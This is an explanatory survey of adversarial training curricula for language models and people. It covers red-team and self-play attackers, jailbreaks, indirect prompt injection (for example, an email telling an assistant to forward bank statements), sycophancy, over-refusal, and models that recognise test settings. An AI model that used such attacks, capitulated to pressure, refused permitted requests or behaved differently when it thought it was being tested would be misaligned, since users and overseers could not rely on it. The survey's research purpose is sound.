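# Curriculum design for adversarial trainers: teaching resistance without capitulation

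## What adversarial trainers do, and how resistance is measured

An adversarial trainer is a person, model or programme that attacks or challenges a learner, either human or AI, to make the learner harder to manipulate. Boxers spar, lawyers rehearse a cross-examination with a colleague playing the other side, and companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. AI developers now do much the same to their models, using both hired people and other models. The curriculum is the choice and order of opponents and attacks that the learner faces.

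An adversarial trainer should teach people and models to resist pressure, but they also need to accept correction when they are wrong and go along with harmless requests that look suspicious. Training them only to yield less would be fairly easy, but learners who refuse everyone have not gained much. The designer therefore has to decide how hard the opponent should push and how honest it should be.

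### Three kinds of trainer

The oldest kind of adversarial trainer is the human sparring partner, such as a friend who plays a hostile interviewer the evening before a job interview. The friend can hold back, ask nastier questions once the candidate can handle the easy ones, and explain afterwards what went wrong.

A red-team model is a language model that attacks other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI red-team model whose targets include a real AI-powered vending machine. The attacker usually sees part of another model's task and can change one thing that model will read, such as a search result. It tests drafts of the change on the target, revises them, and submits the best one. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6.

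In self-play, one model, or copies of it, plays both attacker and victim. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a request so that it might get past safeguards, then answers the rewritten request. Researchers call the model learning to resist attacks the "defender". Wallace and colleagues also describe GPT-Red's training as self-play, though it trains against a population of defenders. Co-training is the broader term for any arrangement in which attacker and defender models learn against each other, whether or not they share weights, the internal numbers that determine what a model writes.

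Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of material, in the simplest case examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Conversations don't have an answer key the way trivia questions do, so developers often leave the scoring to a second model, called a reward model or judge. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including responses that the judge scores highly by mistake.

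Attacks on models come in two main forms. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. A prompt injection is an untrusted instruction that conflicts with what the developer or user wants. Wallace and colleagues distinguish direct injections, which a user types into the chat to override the developer's rules, from indirect ones, which sit in a web page, document or tool output. An example of an indirect injection is an email containing an instruction to forward bank statements, which an assistant reads when someone asks it to summarise their inbox.

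The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the harmful behaviour they aim for. The rate depends on how testers count successes. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a case as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt works, so the rate rises with the number of attempts. Its counterpart, benign compliance, is the share of harmless requests, often worded to look harmful, that a model answers.

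### Capitulation and over-resistance

Capitulation means giving in to pressure that comes with no good reason. A pupil who drops the right answer because the teacher looked doubtful has capitulated, and so has a model that gives dangerous instructions because the request was framed as a short story. Over-resistance means rejecting correct arguments or legitimate requests, and in the extreme case a model refuses everything.

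Researchers who study language models usually call capitulation on factual questions sycophancy, and several groups have measured both it and the opposite fault, failing to update on good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model answered them correctly on its own. When the model was right, the user pushes back without offering new information, and abandoning the correct answer counts as unsupported yielding. When it was wrong, the user supplies relevant evidence, and switching to the correct answer counts as rational updating. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) pairs sycophancy with "stubbornness", defined as keeping the original answer when the supplied context supports a different one.

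These definitions are not interchangeable. The stubbornness test uses deliberately counterfactual context, so a model scores well by following a false document. Other tests score models against the truth. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on an anti-sycophancy dataset accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of valid corrections. Much of this is probably over-resistance, but some may be a response to the simulated user's doubt, since the user offered the right answer and added "I am not sure".

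Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, would judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. By that standard, a hesitant assertion is a weak reason to change an answer, so some of the refusals were defensible. This seems the right way to define the two faults, but experimenters often count whether answers are true instead, because that is much easier.

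Training might itself teach capitulation in at least three ways, all of them still hypotheses. First, if the opponent always wins, the learner sees only failed defences, and none of them earns more reward than giving up at once. Second, if the opponent is always right, the learner can score perfectly by agreeing with every objection without examining the argument. (An opponent who is always wrong teaches it to reject every objection instead.) Third, if a model is rewarded for attacking as well as defending, practice at writing manipulative requests could affect how it responds to them, because the same weights do both jobs.

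### What a designer can vary

People often speak of a "strong" or "tough" opponent as if that settled the matter. It leaves at least five choices open.

Difficulty is how often the trainer beats the learner at the learner's current level. One way to raise it is to give the attacker more attempts to refine an attack before submitting it, as OpenAI does. Variety is the range of attacks, and it can be low even when difficulty is high, as when an attacker always wins with the same trick. Wallace and colleagues want attackers that produce different kinds of attack even for the same goal. They also give no reward for attacks that rely on access a real adversary would not have, because a defender gains little from practicing against them.

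Truthfulness is whether the trainer's arguments are always, sometimes or never true. Disclosure is whether the learner knows, or can tell, that it faces a trainer. A boxer knows this when sparring, but an employee who receives a fake phishing email does not, at least until clicking on it. Designers don't fully control disclosure when the learner is a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment. A model that resists only when it recognises a drill has not learned to resist in deployment.

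An attacker that rewrites requests is faithful if it preserves their intent. Liu and colleagues start from seed requests, some harmful (a program that deletes government files) and some harmless (a program that reads public ones). The attacker has to disguise the harmful seeds and make the harmless ones look harmful without changing the intent of either. If a harmless request becomes harmful but keeps its "harmless" label, training rewards the defender for complying with it. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues have a classifier judge the rewritten request afresh and reward the attacker when the verdict matches the seed's label, which also keeps the mix of harmful and harmless requests balanced. A faithful rewrite can still contain lies, such as a made-up hospital emergency added to a harmful request.

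### Why counting successful resistance misleads

Suppose a tester gives a learner 100 challenges, 50 of them true and 50 false. A learner who always yields handles only the true ones correctly, and a learner who never yields handles only the false ones correctly, so both score 50 per cent without judging any challenge on its merits. If the tester had used only false challenges, the learner who never yields would have scored 100 per cent, and the training would have appeared to be a complete success.

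The remedy is a two-sided score, which counts both the false challenges a learner rejects and the true ones it accepts. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a test in which the model starts with a correct answer and is given a wrong one in half the dialogues, and the reverse in the other half. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward, which rises when the defender refuses a harmful request and falls when it refuses a harmless one, so refusing everything is not a winning strategy.

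A model can resist users' suggestions well and still respond too little to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer that a user suggested, using questions half of which the model had got wrong on its own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the rates were 27 per cent for Opus 5 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5, increases of 6 and 20 percentage points. Opus 5 seems to resist suggestions more because it seldom changes its answer than because it judges sources carefully.

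According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), earlier studies mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers when challenged. The paper also measures how often models correct wrong answers, and finds that the balance between the two depends on how much the model may write before it answers. Even a score that includes both rates is therefore specific to the test format.

Research on people has had the same problem. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out that a person may disbelieve false headlines because they disbelieve headlines in general. They recommend testing with both true and false items and subtracting average belief in the false items from average belief in the true ones, a measure they call discernment. They also note that this subtraction treats believing a false item and disbelieving a true one as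 equally bad, which is a value judgement that researchers ought to make openly.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory gives a more exact way to separate good judgement from general suspicion. Suppose a person rejects 60 per cent of false claims and 20 per cent of true ones before training, then 80 per cent of false claims and 40 per cent of true ones afterwards. The rise in rejected false claims alone doesn't show that their judgement has improved, because they also reject more true ones.

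The theory supposes that every claim produces some degree of suspicion in the listener, and that the listener rejects any claim whose suspicion passes a threshold. False claims are more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard terms. Here a hit is the rejection of a false claim and a false alarm is the rejection of a true one. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

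d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how far apart true and false claims lie in the listener's mind. The second, c, is the listener's threshold for rejecting a claim, measured from a neutral midpoint. A lower c means the listener rejects claims more readily.

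Before training, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.095. After training, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is still 1.095.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 60% | 80% |
| True claims rejected | 20% | 40% |
| Correct, with 50 true and 50 false claims | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.29 | −0.29 |

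The person's threshold for accepting a claim has risen, but they are no better at telling true claims from false ones. Whether this does any harm depends on the claims they meet afterwards. If 90 of every 100 are true, they now judge 62 correctly, down from 78. Among habitual liars, the same shift would help them.

Subtracting one rejection rate from the other leads to the same conclusion in this example, because the gap is 40 points both times, but the two methods don't always agree. If the threshold shifts further, so that the person rejects 95 per cent of false claims and 71 per cent of true ones, d′ is still about 1.10 but the gap shrinks to 24 points. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, raise this objection to difference scores in research on inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened attack on a belief before they meet a strong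 one.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of claim. Researchers can check this with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models using manipulations that should have moved only the threshold, and found that d′ also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. An improvement of 0.1 in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a curriculum works.

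Thresholds are also easy to move. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Prompts that stressed refusal produced an average c of 0.30, while prompts that stressed answering produced 0.55, and the shift was in the same direction for every model. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. The three most advanced models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough. Still, if a system prompt can raise the refusal rate, a higher refusal rate after training is weak evidence that the model has learned to tell attacks from ordinary requests.

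Evidence about adversarial trainers comes from several kinds of work. Theory identifies which opponents could teach a learner anything, given its assumptions. Training experiments with language models can change one feature of the opponent and hold the rest fixed. Laboratory and school studies test whether people benefit and for how long. Tests against unfamiliar attackers check whether the learner can resist tactics its trainer didn't use. Developers' reports cover models in actual use, usually without a comparison group.

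## Theory: what makes an opponent worth training against

Game theory describes where training would end if attacker and defender both kept improving until neither could do better. Reinforcement learning theory covers the narrower question of how much a defender can learn from a single attack. Both are useful for choosing an opponent, though the guarantees from game theory are weaker than they first appear.

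### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues treat red-teaming as a game in which a reward model gives each prompt-response pair a score r between −1 and 1. Unsafe responses score −1, and safe ones score 0 or more depending on how helpful they are. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

Write π_A for the attacker's policy, meaning the probability with which it sends each prompt, and π_D for the defender's, meaning the probability of each response to each prompt. The objective is

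min over π_A, max over π_D, of V(π_A, π_D) = E[r(prompt, response)]

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays the same. The theorem states that at any Nash equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. "Every prompt" includes those the attacker never sends.

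The proof takes a few lines. Let V* be the average score at equilibrium, and pick any prompt x. The attacker could switch to sending x every time. At equilibrium that switch can't help it, so the defender's score on x must be at least V*. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores 0. That can't help either, so V* must be at least 0. Hence

score on x ≥ V* ≥ 0.

The last step of the proof depends on the value of a refusal. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal earns exactly zero, because it is safe but unhelpful, and that a helpful answer can earn more. The proof only requires that a refusal earn at least zero. If refusals scored −0.5, the same reasoning would guarantee only −0.5, which a defender could reach while giving harmful responses half the time. If refusals scored as much as the best answers, the guarantee would hold, but the defender would have no reason to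 answer anything.

When the defender's responses vary from one attempt to the next, the guarantee applies only to its average score, so it doesn't rule out occasional harmful responses. Suppose V* is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. If it did, the defender would give a helpful answer worth 0.5 90% of the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other 10%. The average is 0.35, which is above V*, so the attacker has no reason to start sending the prompt, and the equilibrium holds even though the defender would sometimes respond to it harmfully.

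In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close the gap with a stricter notion, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best possible response to each prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Its response to any prompt then scores at least as well as a refusal would. They acknowledge that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so their training method approximates it by freezing one model while the other learns, then swapping.

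### When refusing everything is also an equilibrium

A defender that refuses everything satisfies the theorem. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that such a defender can also be in equilibrium with an attacker that sends only prompts on which no other response would score higher than refusing. A toy game with two prompts and three defenders shows why. The numbers are the defender's scores.

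| Attacker sends | Refuse everything | Refuse harmful, answer harmless | Answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A harmless request | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests and the defender refuses everything. The defender scores 0, and no other policy would score more against this attacker. The attacker also scores 0, whatever it sends to this defender. Neither can do better by changing its policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

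The same attacker and the selective defender in the middle column also form an equilibrium with a score of 0, so the scores can't be used to tell the useless defender from the ideal one. Even if training reaches the ideal defender, the attacker is by then sending only harmful requests, so the game doesn't reward the defender for staying helpful.

La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers that stay close to a reference attacker which already concentrates on such prompts. This assumption is plausible because training often penalises a model for drifting from its starting point. They prove that if an attacker shifts a share δ of its probability to other prompts, any given defender's average score changes by at most 2δ. If the attacker shifts 5 per cent, a defender can therefore gain at most 0.10 by doing anything other than refusing.

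The analysis then considers only nearby attackers that leave the defender nothing to gain, which is an assumption rather than a result. In the toy game, the equilibrium breaks if just 5 per cent of requests are harmless, because the selective defender earns 0.05 and the one that refuses everything earns 0. Noisy training might well miss such a small difference.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in practice because half of their seed requests are harmless and their training reward, unlike the one in the theorem, also penalises needless refusals. If harmfulness and refusal each count for 1 point, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful request, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and 2 for answering a harmless one. Against a defender that refuses everything, the attacker therefore does best by sending harmless requests, which the defender does best to answer. So refusing everything is not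 an equilibrium of the game they train on, as long as the classifier labels the prompts correctly. The objection holds for the theorem, but I don't think it applies to the method.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues link the two games by treating the extra rules as limits on which policies the players may use. One of these rules is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem then applies unchanged, but it doesn't quite, because the proof relied on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones, if the model can become one, but producing such a defender is roughly what the training was supposed to achieve.

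Subgame perfection also removes the bad equilibrium, because refusing a harmless request is not the best response to it. This helps only if the defender's training includes harmless requests. Wen and colleagues use an equal mix of harmful and harmless ones.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to zero-sum scoring in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish. The defender then practices resisting confusion instead of deception. Their attacker earns its reward only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

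### One set of weights for both roles

The theorem assumes two players who can each change policy alone. In self-play with shared weights they can't, because any update to the defender also alters the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this coupling weakens the attacks.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a score fastest. Let g_D be the gradient for responding well and g_A the gradient for writing successful attacks. If training takes a small step of size η along g_D, the shared weights change the model's attack-writing by approximately

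η (g_A · g_D)

The dot product is positive when the two directions roughly agree, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose. In a model with two weights, let g_D be (1, 0). If g_A is (−0.6, 0.8), the product is −0.6, and each step that improves the defender makes the attacker worse. If g_A is (0.6, 0.8), the same step improves both.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that training one model as both attacker and defender leaves it mediocre in both roles because the gradients conflict. When the defender resists, training makes the safe response more likely and the failed attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, training makes that attack more likely and the harmful response less likely. But an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work. Sharing weights only adds an interaction between the two roles' gradients, measured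 by their dot product. The gradients conflict if the dot product is negative, which the argument doesn't establish.

This kind of first-order argument shows that one role can interfere with the other when they share weights, and that separate weights remove this route of interference. It covers one small step and ignores terms in η². It doesn't show how large the interference is, or whether it accumulates or cancels over hundreds of steps. It also doesn't rule out that a large model could keep the roles apart, since the model is given a different instruction in each. Wen and colleagues write that sharing weights "inevitably" causes gradient conflicts, which is more than the argument supports.

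Paulus and colleagues hold that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong, since a model that writes attacks under one instruction may still behave safely under another. Still, practice at writing attacks might teach the model more harmful behaviour that a jailbreak could elicit.

Liu and colleagues reply that shared training works if the rewards are normalised separately for each role, a step they call critical. Suppose a defender wins three exchanges and loses one, scoring 2, 2, 2 and −2, while the attacker scores −2, −2, −2 and 2. Normalising all eight scores together gives every win a weight of 1 and every loss −1. Normalising by role compares each attack only with other attacks, so the successful attack gets 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The rare success then counts three times as much as each failure,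 and the defender's one loss likewise counts three times as much as each of its wins.

This keeps the role that usually wins from dominating the update. It mainly changes the scale of the gradients, so it can't make opposed gradients agree. The case for shared weights therefore rests on how the trained models perform. Later experiments compare their performance with that of La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, which gives each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights.

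### Why difficulty matters

Equilibrium concerns the end of training, and a defender has to learn something on the way there. Many of these projects use group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to the same prompt several times and training compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no gradient. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these "silent groups" and give the chance of avoiding one. If the defender fails an attack with probability p on each of G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

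1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

At a failure rate of 2 per cent, a group of eight has about a 15 per cent chance of containing both successes and failures (1 − 0.98⁸ − 0.02⁸, where 0.98⁸ is 0.851 and 0.02⁸ is negligible). At a failure rate of 50 per cent, the chance is about 99 per cent.

| Defender's failure rate | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Average number of groups per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
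| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 2% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 5% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 57% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 98% | 15% | 6.7 |

An opponent that nearly always wins is therefore as uninformative as one that nearly always loses. Rare failures still teach the defender a good deal. In a group with one failure and seven successes, the failure has an advantage of about −2.47 and each success about 0.35, and the squared advantages sum to 7, as they do in an evenly split group. The drawback is the wait for a mixed group. Bigger groups shorten it (with 32 attempts, the chance of a mixed group at a 2 per cent failure rate rises to 48 per cent), but every attempt takes computing time.

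The penalty for a badly matched opponent also depends on the algorithm. For versions that don't divide by the standard deviation, *Prompt replay* (2026) derives a limit on the expected improvement that is proportional to the variance of the reward, p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 at a 50 per cent failure rate and about 0.02 at 2 per cent, so the limit is roughly thirteen times lower at 2 per cent.

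Average failure rates can hide the problem. If 2 attacks in every 100 always work and the other 98 never do, the defender fails 2 per cent of the time and no group is ever mixed. Because the formula's curve is concave, an average failure rate of 2 per cent can produce mixed groups at most 15 per cent of the time, and any spread in difficulty between attacks lowers that share. To tell whether an attacker is well matched, a designer needs each attack's success rate over repeated attempts.

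Mixed groups are necessary for this kind of learning but don't guarantee it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 training prompts on which a model improved slowly, and 35 of them had produced mixed groups at least as often as the average learnable prompt. Sha and colleagues used a smaller model's results to predict which mathematics problems would produce mixed groups. This more than halved the share of silent groups early in training and saved computation, but final accuracy stayed about the same.

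These results bear on whether an unbeatable opponent teaches a model to capitulate. If resisting earns the same low reward as giving in immediately, group-relative training favours neither. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the general case with 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the update came mostly from the penalty for drifting away from the original model. A model learns to surrender only if surrendering earns a higher reward, for instance because a long failed defence scores below a quick one. People, by contrast, can learn from a single defeat if someone explains it.

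A zero-sum attacker has no reason to keep the contest close. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, point out that its reward can be high when every attempt by the defender fails alike, which is exactly when the defender learns nothing. They train models that use tools, and they give more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary:

weight = 1 + λ (σ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on a task, σ̄ is the average of σ over the tasks built from the same seed, and λ sets how much the weights differ.

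The weight multiplies the attacker's advantage but doesn't change which attacks earn it. When most attacks fail, an attack that sometimes works has an above-average reward, so the weighting pushes the attacker more strongly towards it. That same attack has a below-average reward once the attacker can build tasks that always defeat the defender, and the weighting then pushes the attacker more strongly away from it. The method should therefore help most while the attacker is weak.

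There are other ways to preserve the training signal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that starting with a capable attacker gives the defender's reward meaningful variance early on. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that redraw groups with no signal or build a substitute signal from the model's uncertainty about each word.

### Rewarding the teacher for regret

A more direct remedy is to change what the teacher gets paid for. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained simulated agents to find their way through mazes that another program built. A builder that earns reward only for the agent's failures can simply wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The one they want to train is the protagonist, the other is the antagonist, and the builder's reward is

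regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The builder earns nothing for a sealed maze, which neither agent can solve, or for a maze that both can solve. Suppose the agents get a bonus for speed and score as follows.

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret | Reward for failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
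| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder rewarded only for the protagonist's failure does equally well with the moderate, hard and sealed mazes. A builder rewarded for regret does best with the moderate maze, the easiest that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist solves it, that maze no longer produces regret, and the hard maze gives the builder the highest reward. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone.

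They prove that at a Nash equilibrium where the builder and antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They also prove that if successes and failures are far enough apart in reward, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret selects such a policy.

In the experiments, agents trained this way solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a harder maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against a builder that was rewarded when they failed solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the maze, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs, but the gap on the labyrinth is large.

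Rewarding the attacker for the defender's regret would also correct a defender that refuses everything. In the earlier toy game, that defender scores 0 on a harmless request where 1 was available, so its regret is 1. The attacker would keep sending it harmless requests until it started answering them. Only the selective defender has no regret on either kind of request. Plain zero-sum scoring doesn't separate needless refusals from correct ones because it scores both as 0.

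Regret is hard to measure because, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes, the best policy for each task is generally unavailable, so the best available score is unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead, but if the antagonist also fails at a solvable task, the task looks impossible and the teacher gets no reward for it. The 2024 paper treats it as a more serious problem that several policies can share the lowest worst-case regret and still differ a lot on common tasks. A defender could therefore be as good as possible against the worst attack but mediocre with everyday requests.

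Mazes also have a clear definition of success, which arguments often lack. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives such a definition as a condition for the guarantee that the learner will solve everything solvable. A false claim backed by forged evidence that the learner can't check is something like a maze with no route to the exit, and a learner that rejects it may be showing stubbornness rather than skill.

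### What convergence theorems cannot promise

Liu and colleagues are explicit that their theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Dennis and colleagues make the same concession about learning with several agents. The reason shows up even in a game with one number per player. Let the defender choose x and the attacker choose y, with xy as the defender's score. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, then

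new x = x + ηy  and  new y = y − ηx

so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. Each player is improving against the other's current choice, and together they spiral away from the equilibrium. Taking turns stops the outward spiral for small steps but leaves them circling. Language models in training could do something similar, with the defender forgetting how to handle old attacks while it learns to handle new ones.

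Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium when each player is penalized for moving away from its starting policy. Their proof treats policies as tables, in which the response to one prompt can change without affecting any other. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing one response may change others, and the proof doesn't apply to neural networks.

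Even a model that reached an equilibrium would be safe only by the reward model's standards and only against the attackers the game allows. A harmful response that the reward model scores as safe doesn't violate the theorem. Paulus and colleagues keep their attacker's output close to readable text, which makes the search manageable, and they say they don't aim for robustness to attacks made of unreadable strings.

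It is also hard to tell from training results alone whether training is close to the outcome the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless responses settles near 100 per cent, and they read this as a sign that training is approaching that outcome. But a defender would also score near 100 per cent against an attacker that had stopped finding new attacks, which is one reason to train against a league of varied opponents and to test with attackers the defender has never faced.

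## Experiments that vary how hard the attacker is

If an opponent teaches most when it wins some of the time, a designer has to control how often it wins. Researchers first tried to control this with image classifiers, programs that label pictures, because the strength of an attack on a picture is easy to set.

### Weaker attacks on image classifiers

The attacker changes each pixel by up to a small, fixed amount to make the classifier give the wrong label. It works in small steps, each in a direction that increases the classifier's error, and more steps make a stronger attack. Standard adversarial training uses the full number of steps from the start.

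Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, suspected that classifiers trained against one strong attack fit it too closely. They began with unaltered images and added a step to the attack whenever accuracy had not improved for ten passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classifiers trained with the curriculum alone withstood every test attack on about 41 per cent of images, against 45 to 46 per cent for standard adversarial training. The classifiers also lost their resistance to weaker attacks as training progressed. On a set of house-number photographs, accuracy against six-step attacks fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent within two harder stages of the curriculum.

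The paper's best result on CIFAR-10, 69 per cent, came from combining the curriculum with continued practice on weaker attacks and with rounding every pixel to one of 16 levels. Rounding gives an attacker fewer possible changes. Rounding added less than one point to standard training on CIFAR-10, so the curriculum contributed something to the combined result.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, were concerned that training on strong attacks can lower accuracy on ordinary images. A strong attack can change a picture of a cat so much that the classifier places it among the dogs. Training the classifier to call it a cat then makes it less accurate on ordinary dogs. Their "friendly" method stops the attack once the classifier gets the image wrong, or a few steps later. As the classifier improves, fooling it takes more steps,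 so the difficulty rises without a schedule.

The friendly training experiments also varied the number of extra steps. Beyond about two, accuracy on ordinary images kept falling while accuracy under attack levelled off. In the main comparison, friendly training scored 89.3 per cent on ordinary images and 46.1 per cent under a 20-step attack, against 87.3 and 45.8 per cent for standard training. The method of Cai and colleagues no longer had its large advantage in the same table, scoring 77.4 and 46.1 per cent.

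The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that curriculum methods improve accuracy on ordinary images and shorten training. It also notes that both of these methods adjust attack strength by rule of thumb, without a quantitative criterion. Attacks on language models are even harder to grade because they have no step count to use as a measure of strength.

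### Giving the attacker a head start

AdvGRPO, a method from Microsoft, starts with a strong attacker instead of a weak one. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues describe it in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

The attacker first trains for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, which stays fixed. During this stage, the single-message success rate of an attacker with 14 billion weights rises from 23 to 79 per cent on harmful goals held out from training. The attacker then trains against Qwen2.5-7B, the open model with 7 billion weights that the developers want to protect. The two models take turns, each learning for ten steps while the other stays fixed.

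GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It scores the defender's response to a harmful goal from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's main reward is

a(c + d) / 200

and the defender receives 1 minus this amount. A refusal scores near zero on a, so the defender keeps its full reward. A detailed but harmless reply could do worse. If the judge considered it fully on topic, with a = 10, c = 0 and d = 10, the attacker would earn 0.5 and the defender would lose half its reward. The formula may therefore favour a curt refusal over a safe and informative answer.

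The attacker earns a second reward for the quality of its message, but this reward falls to zero if the message abandons the harmful goal. Training normalises the two rewards separately before adding them. If the first reward had a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group of attempts and the second only 0.04, the first would count ten times as much in a plain sum. With normalisation, their influence depends on the weights the designers chose, 1.0 and 0.5.

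Half of the requests in training for AdvGRPO's defender are harmless, and the defender earns its reward on these by giving relevant, detailed answers, which removes the incentive to refuse everything. But the harmless requests reach the defender in plain form, and every message the attacker writes has a harmful goal, so the defender could score well partly by distrusting elaborate messages. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious.

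Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed one component at a time and trained each version three times, using a different random seed each time to vary the chance events in training. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, the WildJailbreak test used here contains disguised ones, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks circulated online. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the mean and standard deviation in per cent.

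| Version | HarmBench attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | XSTest benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Roles switch every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |

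Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the effect of the head start to how easily an untrained attacker loses. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so the defender soon wins nearly every exchange and has few mixed groups to learn from.

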